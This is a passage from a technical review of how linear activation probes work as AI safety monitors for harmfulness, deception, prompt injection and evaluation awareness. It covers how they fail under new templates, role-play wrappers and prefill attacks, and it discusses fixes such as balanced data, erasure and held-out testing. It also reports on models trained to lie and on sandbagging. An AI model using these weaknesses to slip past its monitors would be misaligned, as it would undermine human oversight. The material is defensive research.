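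One can also check for leftover confounds after training by testing whether the probe separates two collections of harmless prompts. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested two probes this way. The early-layer probe separated the harmless collections with an AUROC of 0.866, but harmful from harmless prompts in the same benchmark with only 0.643, so it evidently detected topic or source more than harm. The middle-layer probe was better at separating harmful from harmless prompts, with an AUROC of 0.933, but still separated the two harmless collections with 0.792.

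The rule about splits matters because a test is too easy if it includes near-copies of training prompts. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) uses a strict split. Its dataset consists of 340 sentence contexts filled with pairs of words such as "man" and "woman". No context appears on both sides of the split, so both sentences of a pair always fall on the same side.

### Evaluation prompts in two formats

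Devbunova applied the balanced design to evaluation awareness in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, using Llama-3.1-8B. Earlier studies had usually compared benchmark questions with chat messages, so every evaluation prompt had a rigid format and every deployment prompt was free-form. Devbunova added the two missing combinations, casual evaluation prompts and benchmark-format deployment prompts, which made four groups:

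- evaluation prompts in benchmark format, from the exam and maths benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K;
- evaluation prompts in casual format, from MuTual, a test of dialogue comprehension, using only the first turn of each dialogue;
- deployment prompts in casual format, from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with chatbots;
- deployment prompts in benchmark format, made by having the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrite ShareGPT messages as test questions.

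The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, against 113 for the chat messages. To match the lengths, Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 bands by length and drew as many chat messages as questions from each band, which left 1,076 prompts of each kind. When rewriting prompts, DeepSeek-V3 sometimes filled in an answer. After these answers were removed, the ordinary probe labelled 94–95% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation, up from 55–70%, so the answers had been hiding part of the effect of format.

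Devbunova trained two kinds of logistic regression probe on the last token's activations. The ordinary probe was trained only on benchmark-format evaluation prompts and casual deployment prompts, and the balanced probe on all four combinations of format and purpose. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe labelled as evaluation at layer 24.

| Prompts | Ordinary probe | Balanced probe |
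|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Deployment, casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deployment, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The ordinary probe's labels depended almost entirely on format. It labelled 94.5% of the reformatted deployment prompts as evaluation, but none of the casual evaluation prompts. After balanced training, the probe mislabelled 7.2% of the reformatted deployment prompts and correctly labelled all of the casual evaluation prompts. Results at other layers were similar. Tone had little effect. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote chat messages in formal, academic language without a test format, the ordinary probe labelled almost none of them as evaluation.

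This is strong evidence that the ordinary probe relied on format, but weaker evidence that the balanced probe detects evaluation. Devbunova tested the balanced probe on a random 20% of the same four groups, so every format in the test had also appeared in training. The source also still predicted the label, because all the deployment prompts came from ShareGPT and none of the evaluation prompts did. The probe could therefore have learned what ShareGPT users tend to ask about. The MuTual prompts were also shorter than the others, since the length matching covered only the two original groups.

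AdvBench and HarmBench are benchmarks of harmful requests, and neither probe labelled any of 920 prompts from them as evaluation. A probe that detected evaluation in general might have flagged some, though a plainly worded harmful request may contain no sign that it comes from a test.

The test examples need to be balanced as well as the training examples. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) computed a direction from 16 matched pairs of prompts, in which one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. In all six models studied, the direction separated evaluation from deployment with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But the test compared users' chat messages with prompts from a benchmark on honesty, so format again predicted the label. Random directions did worse, which makes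 it less likely that any direction would have worked, but doesn't rule out that this one separated the prompts by format.

### Filling the missing cells

In *NeuronFuzz*, Xu, Roslan and colleagues (2026) raised the AUROC on unwrapped prompts from 0.834 to 0.989 for Llama-3.1-8B by extracting features from matched pairs in shared wrappers instead of from plain prompts.

Kale and Vishwanath tested which additions to a training set matter by adding two kinds of harmless example while keeping the classifier and layer fixed. A clean twin is the same moment of the same task without the injection. A look-alike has the attack's formatted block, but with a harmless notice in place of the attacker's request. The table shows the percentage of harmless cases that the probes flagged in applications that also appeared in training, as a median across six models. The last column covers ordinary instructions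 to human readers, such as a request to bring a laptop to a meeting, which none of the probes saw in training.

| Training data | Clean twins | Look-alikes | Ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard data | 57% | 96% | 85% |
| + clean moments from other positions | 45% | 94% | 80% |
| + clean twins | 22% | 89% | 50% |
| + look-alikes | 37% | 12% | 42% |
| + clean twins and look-alikes | 16% | 9% | 26% |

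Adding the same number of clean moments from other positions helped much less than adding the twins, so the benefit came from the matching and not just from more harmless data. Each addition mainly removed the shortcut it was designed for. The twins did little about look-alikes, and both error rates fell only when the two additions were used together.

The results still reflected a gap in the training data, which contained harmless look-alikes in only one attack template, while other templates appeared only in attacks. With the full training set, which also included attacks without formatting, the probe flagged 11% of look-alikes in the template with harmless examples, but 49% in two of the others. That is still much better than the 92% for the same classifier on the standard data. Matching also reduced detection of plain-text attacks in applications absent from training. At the default threshold,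 the probe flagged only 58% of them, compared with 89% after standard training.

Besides removing the shortcut, covering more templates can bring the difference of means closer to the direction of v. With equal cells, the difference of means is twice the sum of v and the average interaction, and interactions that point in unrelated directions partly cancel in this average. If each interaction is as long as v, and all of them are perpendicular to v and to each other, the difference of means lies 45° from v with one template, 27° with four and 14° with sixteen. Interactions that all the templates share don't cancel, so sixteen versions of the same role-play may help little more than one. Balancing also doesn't guarantee that scores stay the same across templates, because v itself can overlap with the template shift, so some methods remove template effects statistically.

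Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that training on a few varied styles can be enough for a probe to work on styles it wasn't trained on. Kumar trained probes to separate honest from deceptive answers by Gemma 3 models, then tested them on eight styles, with 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers in each. Probes trained without style variation had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on ordinary answers, but the probe on the 27-billion-parameter model did no better than chance on the new styles. When Kumar added pirate, formal, robotic and poetic answers to the training data, the mean AUROC on the four remaining styles was 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the 27-billion-parameter model.

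### Properties that coincide in every cell

Balancing styles did not let Kumar determine what his probes detected. In his main dataset, a system prompt asked the model either to be honest or to give false answers, so every deceptive example contained the instruction to deceive, whatever its style. The model still answered correctly in 29% to 41% of these examples. The probes scored these cases almost exactly like successful lies, with AUROCs of 0.998 to 1.000 for both. They could therefore have been detecting the instruction, an intention to deceive or both, but not whether the answer was false.

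Jayabahu explains this ambiguity in general terms using his game, in which a model should report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The table shows the four possible cases.

| Speaker | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

In ally conversations, the true bit and the prescribed answer always coincide, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. Adding more ally data therefore cannot show which of the two a probe measures. Training data from ally conversations alone could still pass every check on templates and length, because both values of the bit appear in the same format and changing the bit changes a single digit.

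With rivals, the two are opposites, so any probe fitted on ally conversations satisfies

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the true bit

when tested on rival conversations. The score of 0.006 on Gemma 2 9B reported earlier is therefore also a score of 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

Jayabahu separated the labels by adding rival conversations, labelled with the true bit, to the training data. He also had the model answer in a letter code that changed on every trial, so a probe could not succeed by predicting a particular letter. No weighted sum of the speaker and the prescribed answer gives the true bit in all four cases, so a linear probe that succeeds on all of them must use other information in the activations.

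He compared the two kinds of training data on five setups in which reinforcement learning had taught models to lie to rivals at least 99.6% of the time. The setups used Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3.1-8B and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. When tested at the final layer on the true bit in rival conversations, probes trained only on ally conversations had AUROCs between 0.000 and 0.056, while probes trained on both ally and rival conversations reached 1.000 in every setup. The earlier caveat about unequal training sets applies to all five setups.

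Ally-only training does not always reverse the ranking. In two other setups, with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the models gave every rival the same answer regardless of the bit. The ally-only probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 in these setups, so they mostly ranked the true bit correctly. The training labels were equally ambiguous in all seven setups, and an operator could not have predicted the outcome from accuracy on ally conversations.

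The main limitation is that the system prompt states the bit, so the probes trained on both kinds of conversation may only be reading a copy of the input. Jayabahu tried a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. On Gemma 2 9B, a probe trained on both kinds of conversation was at chance through layer 16 and rose to 1.000 in later layers. This counts against simple copying, because probes could read the bit by layer 4 when the prompt stated it. However, none of the models lied reliably in this version.

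He advises training truth probes on both truthful and deceptive contexts whenever labelled deceptive examples exist. An operator may have none if nobody has yet caught the model lying. Harmfulness probes have a similar problem, because harmfulness and refusal nearly always occur together on plain requests, but the missing examples are easier to find. They are harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless requests that it refuses, like those Zhao and colleagues used.

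### New templates and changed meanings

Matched pairs provide no information about the interaction in a template left out of training, unless it resembles the interactions in the templates included. Kumar's four unseen styles were all ways of phrasing an answer, so his result doesn't show that a probe would work on a request hidden in a cipher or spread over several turns. Only testing on held-out templates can show how far beyond the training templates a probe works, and the result applies only to the templates tested.

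Pairing also relies on each request keeping its label when the wrapper changes, but some wrappers change the label. "Explain why it is wrong to do the following" can make a harmful request harmless, and "Add an insult aimed at the reader's religion" can make a harmless one harmful. In both cases, the two prompts in a pair should have the same label, but copying the labels of the bare requests gives them different ones, so the probe is trained on a distinction that no longer exists. Dataset builders can avoid this by labelling the complete prompt and dropping any pair whose two prompts no longer differ as intended.

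Devbunova's reformatted deployment prompts raise the same difficulty. They are labelled deployment because a real user asked the original question, but DeepSeek-V3 rewrote it as a four-option multiple-choice item, which arguably makes it a test question. Some of the ordinary probe's 94.5% error may therefore come from debatable labels.

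## Fitting methods that remove or penalise the template's contribution

Balanced training data stop the template from predicting the label, but a probe's scores can still shift from one template to another. Several methods are designed to remove that shift, either while fitting the probe or by altering its input activations. Some require the operator to know which template each request used, some need only labelled examples in several templates, and some use no labels at all. Researchers have tested most of these methods on truth-related tasks or changes of dataset, and hardly any on a change of chat template.

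### Subtracting each template's mean

The simplest correction is to centre the activations, which means subtracting from each one the average activation x̄_t under its template:

x′ = x − x̄_t

If half of the examples in template t are harmful, the label terms in the earlier sum cancel and x̄_t equals m + u_t. Centring then removes the template shift exactly, whatever its direction. It does not remove the interaction, so template C in the earlier example would still have a gap of only 0.2.

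If the probe is already fitted, centring subtracts w · x̄_t from every score under template t, which is equivalent to giving each template its own threshold. Centring before fitting also prevents the probe from using the shift between template means as a shortcut.

Centring introduces errors when templates contain different shares of harmful examples. If a template's share is π and the mean scores of its two classes differ by g, centring moves the harmful mean to (1 − π)g and the harmless mean to −πg. In the table, both templates start with class means of 3 and 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

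| | Half the examples harmful | A tenth harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score that centring subtracts | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Harmful requests after centring | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Harmless requests after centring | −1.5 | −0.3 |
| Caught / wrongly flagged at threshold 0 | 93% / 7% | 99.7% / 38% |
| Caught / wrongly flagged at threshold 1.2 | 62% / 0.3% | 93% / 7% |

After centring, a single threshold no longer works for both templates. The AUROC within each template stays at 0.98, so it does not reveal the problem.

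The remedy is easy for chat templates because the operator's own software adds them. The operator can put the same set of requests, half of them harmful, through every template and compute each template's mean from those. Averages over live traffic are riskier because they depend on the share of harmful requests and the topics users ask about. On a dataset unlike their training data, the probes that Tsatsos tested flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A template whose users often ask such questions would have a high mean, and subtracting it would lower the scores of real attacks. Wrappers are harder to correct for because the operator rarely knows which one a user has chosen.

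### Averaging directions over templates

An operator who can't identify the template at run time can instead compute a difference of means r_t within each of K templates and average the results:

r̄ = (1/K) Σ_t r_t

Averaging the per-template directions r_t requires labelled examples of both classes in every template, but the classes need not be in equal proportions, because the template shift cancels within each r_t. A template with an unusually wide gap between the classes will dominate the average unless one first scales the directions to equal length.

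Averaging makes the direction less dependent on any one prompt. Like balancing the training data, however, it does not remove interactions common to all the templates, and it may leave a shift in the scores.

The method also assumes that some direction works in every template. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found a direction that works across several kinds of truth. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with true and false statements about facts, logic, fiction, ethics and definitions, then tested them on two kinds of lying. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with the user. In the other, the prompt asked for dishonest statements, so a true statement counted as the lie. Probes trained on a single kind of truth scored AUROCs of about 0.55 on these lies, little better than chance, but a probe trained on all the domains together performed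 well on every one. The researchers pooled the examples instead of averaging directions. Because every test domain also appeared in training, the result shows that those domains share a direction, but not that it would work in a new one.

They also found a better way to compare directions than the ordinary cosine. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, the Mahalanobis cosine between probes w_A and w_B is

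w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A · w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)

The correlation between two probes' scores on the test data accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between domains. The ordinary cosine similarity between the probes' weight vectors accounted for only 56%, because it gives equal weight to directions along which the activations barely vary. An operator could use the correlation to check which templates' probes agree before averaging them.

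### Erasing the directions that predict the template

Erasure methods remove whatever a linear classifier could use to tell the templates apart. They need template names for the training examples but not at run time. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) works in rounds:

1. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the template from the activations.
2. Scale its weight vector to length 1, call it a, and replace each activation x with x − (a · x)a.
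3. Repeat until no linear classifier does better than chance.

Each round of iterative nullspace projection (INLP) deletes one dimension, together with anything else the model encodes along it. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) found that INLP makes random changes to the activations as it removes its target. Projecting out the difference of means and a method called LEACE were both more precise. The paper tested these methods on linguistic features, not safety probes.

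*LEACE* (2023) derives its eraser in a single formula, with no rounds:

x′ = x − Σ^{1/2} P Σ^{−1/2} (x − μ)

Here μ is the mean activation and Σ the covariance matrix. Reading from the right, Σ^{−1/2} rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P projects them onto the directions that covary with the template, and Σ^{1/2} undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result gives every template the same mean activation. No linear classifier can then predict the template with lower expected loss than a constant guess. Of all the affine maps (linear maps plus a constant) that achieve this, this one makes the smallest average squared change to the activations.

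The same work gives another formula for when the template is known at run time. It subtracts the template's mean, which is what a linear regression on the template's name would predict, and adds back the overall mean, so the result differs from centring only by a constant.

Not knowing the template has a cost whenever the template direction overlaps with the label direction. If the two have a cosine of 0.6, projecting out the template direction leaves

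√(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8

of the label signal's length. For equal, round clouds that start 3 standard deviations apart, the gap falls to 2.4. The AUROC drops only from 0.98 to 0.96, but the detection rate at 1% false positives drops from 75% to 53%. At a cosine of 0.95, less than a third of the length survives and the AUROC is about 0.75. Centring with correct means would have kept the whole gap.

A more sophisticated linear eraser can't avoid this loss, because a linear score ignores the template shift only if its weights are perpendicular to that shift, and such weights can keep at most 0.8 in this example. A variant called SPLINCE preserves the covariance between the activations and the label, but a probe refitted after it would have the same limit here.

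Erasure can also fail in ways that are harder to notice. If harmful requests are more common in one template, the directions that predict the template include part of the label signal, and erasure removes that part too. LEACE also removes at most K − 1 directions when fitted on K templates, because the templates' means have at most K − 1 independent differences. The shift caused by a new template may lie outside those directions.

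The third is the interaction between template and harmfulness. Suppose template B raises the scores of harmful requests and lowers those of harmless ones by the same amount. The overall means under A and B are equal, so LEACE leaves the activations unchanged, though one could still tell the templates apart within each class. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) studies this kind of leakage in embeddings from general-purpose models, and compares erasure over the whole dataset with erasure within each task label. For a harmfulness probe, erasure within each label would mean equalising the templates' means separately for harmful and harmless requests. This would remove both the interaction and the shift, but might also remove more of the label signal.

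That work also points out that a score with the same mean under two templates can still distinguish them when measured by ranking. If every request scores 0 under template A, while under template B three quarters score −1 and a quarter score 3, both means are 0. But a random request under A outscores a random one under B 75% of the time, and a threshold of 1.5 flags only requests under B.

In the closest tests on safety-related probes, researchers either used erasure for a different purpose or selected directions to keep. After removing four directions that separated true from false in every domain, Ying and colleagues still found directions that worked well in one domain but performed close to chance in the others. A probe trained on a single template could likewise learn a direction that works only with that template, even if a general one exists.

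Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, restricted a deception probe to selected directions in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. They computed the top 100 principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, from role-play conversations. A probe trained on the full role-play activations had AUROCs of 0.706 on reports about insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). When they used labelled examples from each new dataset to choose about 15 components, but still trained the probe on role-play alone, the AUROCs rose to 0.929 and 0.832. The role-play data therefore contained a direction that transferred, but training on the full activations did not recover it.

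An operator facing an unknown template has no such labels. Yoo and Skapars therefore had a language model read the examples at either end of each component and rate how well the contrast would generalise. Keeping the 19 highest-rated components gave 0.881 on insider trading, but only 0.662 on sandbagging. Choosing components by their variance or their weight in the original probe worked much less well. The study covers one model and one training set. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) reports a similar benefit across 10 datasets from components computed on contrasting personas. Both papers study a change of dataset, which usually alters the template, the topic and the kind of deception together.

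### Penalising differences between paraphrases

Instead of deleting directions, one can search for a direction that gives consistent scores. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, does this without labels. It pairs each question with the answer "Yes" and with the answer "No", and a probe assigns each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimises

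(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

averaged over the questions. The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to one, and the second rules out the useless solution of 0.5 for both.

Before training the probe, Burns and colleagues subtract the mean activation of the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the probe could achieve a low loss by detecting which word comes last. They also normalise separately for each prompt wording, which amounts to centring per template. Because they balanced the labels, this avoids the failure in the table above.

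CCS was tested on six language models and ten datasets, with about nine prompt wordings per dataset. Its average accuracy was 71.2%, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers, excluding one model that had been trained on the test tasks. The standard deviation of accuracy across wordings was 3.2 percentage points for CCS and 6.1 for the models' answers. But it was only 2.4 points for a logistic regression trained with labels on the same normalised activations, so the gain in stability may not come from the consistency loss. The experiments did not include a probe on unnormalised activations, which would have isolated the effect of centring. All ten datasets were for tasks such as question answering and sentiment classification.

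Nothing in the CCS loss penalises differences between wordings. EleutherAI, a research group, added such a penalty in a method called VINC-S, which it developed with outside collaborators in 2023. VINC-S looks for the unit vector w that maximises

wᵀ (α A_conf + β A_inv + γ A_cons + σ A_sup) w

The A_inv term is minus the average variance of scores among paraphrases of the same statement. The other terms reward a wide spread of scores between statements, opposite scores for a statement and its negation, and a large gap between labelled true and false examples. The solution is the leading eigenvector of the matrix in brackets, so one calculation finds it. The invariance term isn't enough on its own, because any direction along which the activations hardly vary would satisfy it.

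The team tested VINC-S on models from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), which had been fine-tuned to answer truthfully when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it mentioned "Bob". They trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested whether the probes could separate true from false on harder questions with Bob. Averaged over all layers, the best settings reached an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.63 for the plain difference of means and 0.611 for an unsupervised baseline. The team chose those settings from a sweep of many, so the lead may be partly luck. They write that paraphrase invariance "might be slightly useful" and that the negation term hurt performance when they averaged over layers. They describe the empirical side of the project as "largely unsuccessful".

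Two features of the set-up may have hidden a benefit from the penalty. The team had already used LEACE to erase which paraphrase each activation came from, so the penalty could act only on differences that varied from statement to statement. They also averaged every test score over the paraphrases, which removes much of the same variation, and they report that such averaging had a large effect on performance. An operator could likewise run each request under several templates and average the scores, but this would take several passes through the model.

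Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, train a small network that splits each activation into one vector for the request's goal and another for its framing. They use pairs of prompts that share a goal but differ in framing, and pairs that share a framing but differ in goal. The loss has three parts:

L = L_contrastive + λ₁ · L_overlap + λ₂ · L_reconstruction

The first part pulls together the goal vectors of prompts that share a goal, and the framing vectors of prompts that share a framing. The second penalises the squared dot product of the goal and framing vectors, and the third requires that the original activation can be rebuilt from both. Farzam and colleagues advise against forcing the dot product to zero, because that can discard information about how goal and framing interact, which a safety monitor may need. Their jailbreak detector looks for anomalies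 in the framing vector. A template-invariant harmfulness monitor would use the goal vector instead, because a detector of unusual framings may also flag harmless role-play.

### The most prominent feature of the prompt

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, argue that methods like CCS find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations, whether or not it relates to truth. They support this partly with a short proof that any yes-or-no feature h of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, can achieve zero CCS loss. If p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, the two probabilities add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so the loss is zero. The loss therefore can't favour truth over any other such feature, and what the probe learns depends on which feature is easiest to find.

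They found that this happens in practice. They randomly added the word "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of film review prompts for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Accuracy at classifying the reviews' sentiment fell to 50% for CCS and two other unsupervised methods. The other two mostly detected the added word, as did many CCS runs, some with perfect accuracy. When the prompt instead included a character's opinion, "Alice thinks it is positive", the probes predicted Alice's opinion. Logistic regression trained with labels worked well in all the experiments.

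Ordinary changes of wording also affected the unsupervised probes. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, an instruction to interpret each question literally raised their accuracy on Chinchilla, though the differences were less systematic on other models. Training on several prompt templates at once did not reliably help.

One approach is to remove prominent features before fitting the probe. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the normalisation in CCS removes only the most salient difference, which is between the two answer words, and that the next most salient may not be knowledge. It proposes normalising within clusters of similar activations. This amounts to centring by template, with the clusters as guesses at the templates. It depends on each cluster containing similar shares of both classes, because if the clusters followed the label,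 normalising would erase the difference between the classes.

Burns has suggested that only a few features in a model would behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because predicting internet text rewards a model for representing what many people and groups believe, and all of those beliefs would be consistent under negation. They concede that their probes may have detected only whether Alice's stated opinion matched the answer in the prompt, not what she believed.

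A paraphrase penalty is a partial defence against known distractors. If every question appears once with "Banana" and once with "Shed", a direction that tracks the word gives the two versions different scores and is penalised. If each question keeps the same word in all its paraphrases, the penalty has no effect. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested unsupervised methods, and methods trained only on easy examples, on datasets built around three realistic difficulties in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. No method performed reliably well, including ensembles and combinations of the two approaches.

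The objection matters less for harmfulness, which has many labelled examples, than for deception, for which an operator may have none. Labels help only if they distinguish the property from competing properties, as Jayabahu's game with allies and rivals showed.

### Training for the worst template

When the training data is labelled and covers several templates, one can also change what the fit optimises. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a rare template has little influence. In an invented example, 99% of the training prompts are plain and 1% use a role-play wrapper. One probe misclassifies 2% of the plain prompts and 50% of the wrapped ones, for an average error of 2.5%. Another misclassifies 4% and 10%, for an average of 4.1%. Minimising the average loss favours the first probe, although it is useless on role-play prompts.

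Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the largest loss in any group:

min over w of max over c of L_c(w)

Here each group c would be one combination of label and template, so harmless role-play counts separately from harmful role-play. This criterion would favour the second probe. The operator has to define the groups in advance and have enough examples in each. A group with many wrong labels can dominate the fit and make the probe worse on the others. If a probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred examples perfectly, the loss approaches zero in every group, so the worst-group criterion has little effect unless the operator limits the size of the weights or stops training early.

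Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) requires that one probe be optimal in every template at once. A common version adds a penalty to the total loss:

Σ_t [ L_t(w) + λ · (dL_t(s·w)/ds at s = 1)² ]

The derivative measures whether scaling all the scores under template t up or down would reduce the loss there. If it would, the probe is not optimal for that template. Under template C, for example, scaling the scores down would reduce the loss, because they separate the classes far less well than their size implies.

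IRM has the same weakness as centring when templates contain different shares of harmful requests. Even if each class has the same score distribution in two templates, the best offset for logistic regression differs by ln 9, or about 2.2, between a template that is half harmful and one that is a tenth harmful. The penalty would count this difference as a failure of invariance unless one weights the classes equally in each template. A few templates also constrain the probe in only a few directions, so it may still respond to the shift from an unseen template.

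Neither method appears to have a published test on safety probes. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes group DRO as a standard tool for improving accuracy on the worst group, but applies it to training models to reason, grouping problems by their current difficulty for the model. Testing either method on a harmfulness probe would take little work, since a balanced dataset already contains the matched pairs and template names.

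## Testing on templates and datasets held out of training

Balanced data and fitting penalties use only the templates in the training set, so an operator also has to test the probe on templates left out of that set. Many evaluations instead use a random split of the prompts, which can completely hide a failure on new templates.

### Why a random split hides the problem

A random split puts prompts from every source into both the training and test sets, so a format that predicts the label in one also predicts it in the other. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath compared a standard probe with one trained on matched examples. In the usual test, both probes had AUROCs close to 1.00. When they compared each attack with the same point in the same task without the injection, the median AUROC was 0.87 for the standard probe and 0.98 for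 the probe trained on matched examples.

A random split has a second flaw if the dataset repeats each request in many templates. Suppose 200 requests appear in 20 templates each, and 80% of the 4,000 prompts go into training. For any test prompt, the chance that the other 19 versions of its request are all in the test set too is about 0.2¹⁹, or one in 19 trillion. The test set will almost certainly contain no new requests, so a probe can do well by memorizing the ones in the training set.

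### Leaving out one template at a time

A better test holds out requests and templates together. It starts from matched pairs that appear in every template:

1. Set aside a fifth of the pairs, in all their versions, for testing.
2. Leave out one template. Train the probe on the remaining pairs in the other templates, and use only those prompts to choose the layer, token position and threshold.
3. Score this frozen probe on the test pairs, both in the left-out template and in the training templates.
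4. Train a second probe on the training pairs in the left-out template, and score it on the same test pairs.
5. Train a classifier that sees only the words of the frozen probe's training prompts, and score it on the same test pairs too.
6. Repeat for every template. Report each one separately, with the AUROC and the detection and false-positive rates at the original threshold.

The comparison in step 3 isolates the effect of the template because both sides use the same requests. The other two classifiers help explain a good or bad result. The table gives invented AUROCs on a held-out template.

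| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Word classifier | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.70 | The probe works on the new template and uses more than vocabulary |
| 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.70 | The information is there, but along a different direction |
| 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.70 | A linear probe can't read the information at this layer and position |
| 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | The probe works, but so would a much simpler text filter |

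Reporting the result for each held-out template separately matters because an average can hide a complete failure on one of them. Nine AUROCs of 0.98 and one of 0.50 average 0.93. The ten results are not independent either, since any two training sets share eight of their nine templates. Tsatsos warns that similar overlap made the confidence intervals in his tests too narrow.

The result also depends on how much the held-out template resembles the training templates. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) studied prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply. It trained probes on harmful requests in 15 prefill templates and tested them on ten new ones from the same family of compliant-sounding openings. It also used a stricter set with no overlap in wording. Four templates in that set led a Qwen2.5 model to produce harmful replies. A probe at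 layer 4 fired every time under one of them and never under the other three, while a probe at layer 19 never fired under any of the four. Operators should therefore hold out similar templates together, such as all versions of one role-play.

### High accuracy within a dataset, low accuracy outside it

Several studies have applied part of this protocol to datasets. Wang, Wei and colleagues (*False Sense of Security*, 2025) trained probes on seven chat models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes took the last token's activation in the last layer as input. When they combined one harmful and one harmless dataset and tested on a random 20% of the prompts, accuracy was above 98% for every model and pair of datasets.

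They then tested the probes on datasets held out of training. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The held-out prompts came from Dolly (harmless) and from HarmBench and AdvBench (harmful). The table gives the range of accuracy across the seven models.

| Harmful training set | Random split | Dolly | HarmBench | AdvBench |
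|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 79.2–87.6% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 89.0–95.2% | 0.0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

The probes missed most of the unseen harmful requests, and they did no better in larger models than in small ones. Probes at the first and middle layers also failed, with 23% to 46% accuracy on AdvBench in the three models the researchers checked.

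Wang and colleagues ran three further experiments to find out what the probes had learned. First, they trained naive Bayes classifiers, which use only word counts, on the same pairs of datasets. Within a dataset, the classifiers reached 84% to 100% accuracy, mostly above 95%.

Second, they had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the sentence pattern, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts correctly labelled only 8% to 37% of these cleaned prompts as harmless. GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench to change the sentence pattern as well, and accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%.

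The third experiment tested the probes on the safe questions in XSTest, which contain alarming words. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these questions as harmful. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned sentence patterns and trigger words instead of harmfulness.

### A moved threshold or a lost ranking

These results show that the probes would make bad monitors at the thresholds they learned, but not whether the probes could still rank harmful requests above harmless ones. AdvBench contains only harmful requests, so accuracy on it is just the detection rate at a fixed threshold. That rate would fall if all the scores shifted, as under template B in the earlier invented example, or if the probes lost the ranking, as under template C.

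In 14 of the 28 combinations of model, training set and unseen harmful set, the probe flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of the harmful prompts. For example, the Llama-3.1-70B probe trained with ForbiddenQuestions flagged 5.4% of Dolly and 0.4% of AdvBench. If both sets of scores are normally distributed with the same spread, the AUROC between them is about 0.23, so no single threshold would separate these two datasets well.

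However, Dolly and AdvBench also differ in style. If the probe gives every AdvBench-style prompt a low score, it could still rank harmful requests above harmless ones written in that style. Checking this requires harmless prompts in the AdvBench style.

The cleaned prompts come closest to such a comparison, and they suggest that some of the ranking survived. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe classified 99.5% of the original AdvBench prompts correctly and flagged 79.4% of the cleaned ones. Under the same assumptions about the scores, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.89. Kale and Vishwanath directly measured a similar combination of a high false-positive rate and fairly good ranking. Their standard probes flagged a median of 80% of injection-free twins but ranked the attacks above them with an AUROC of 0.87.

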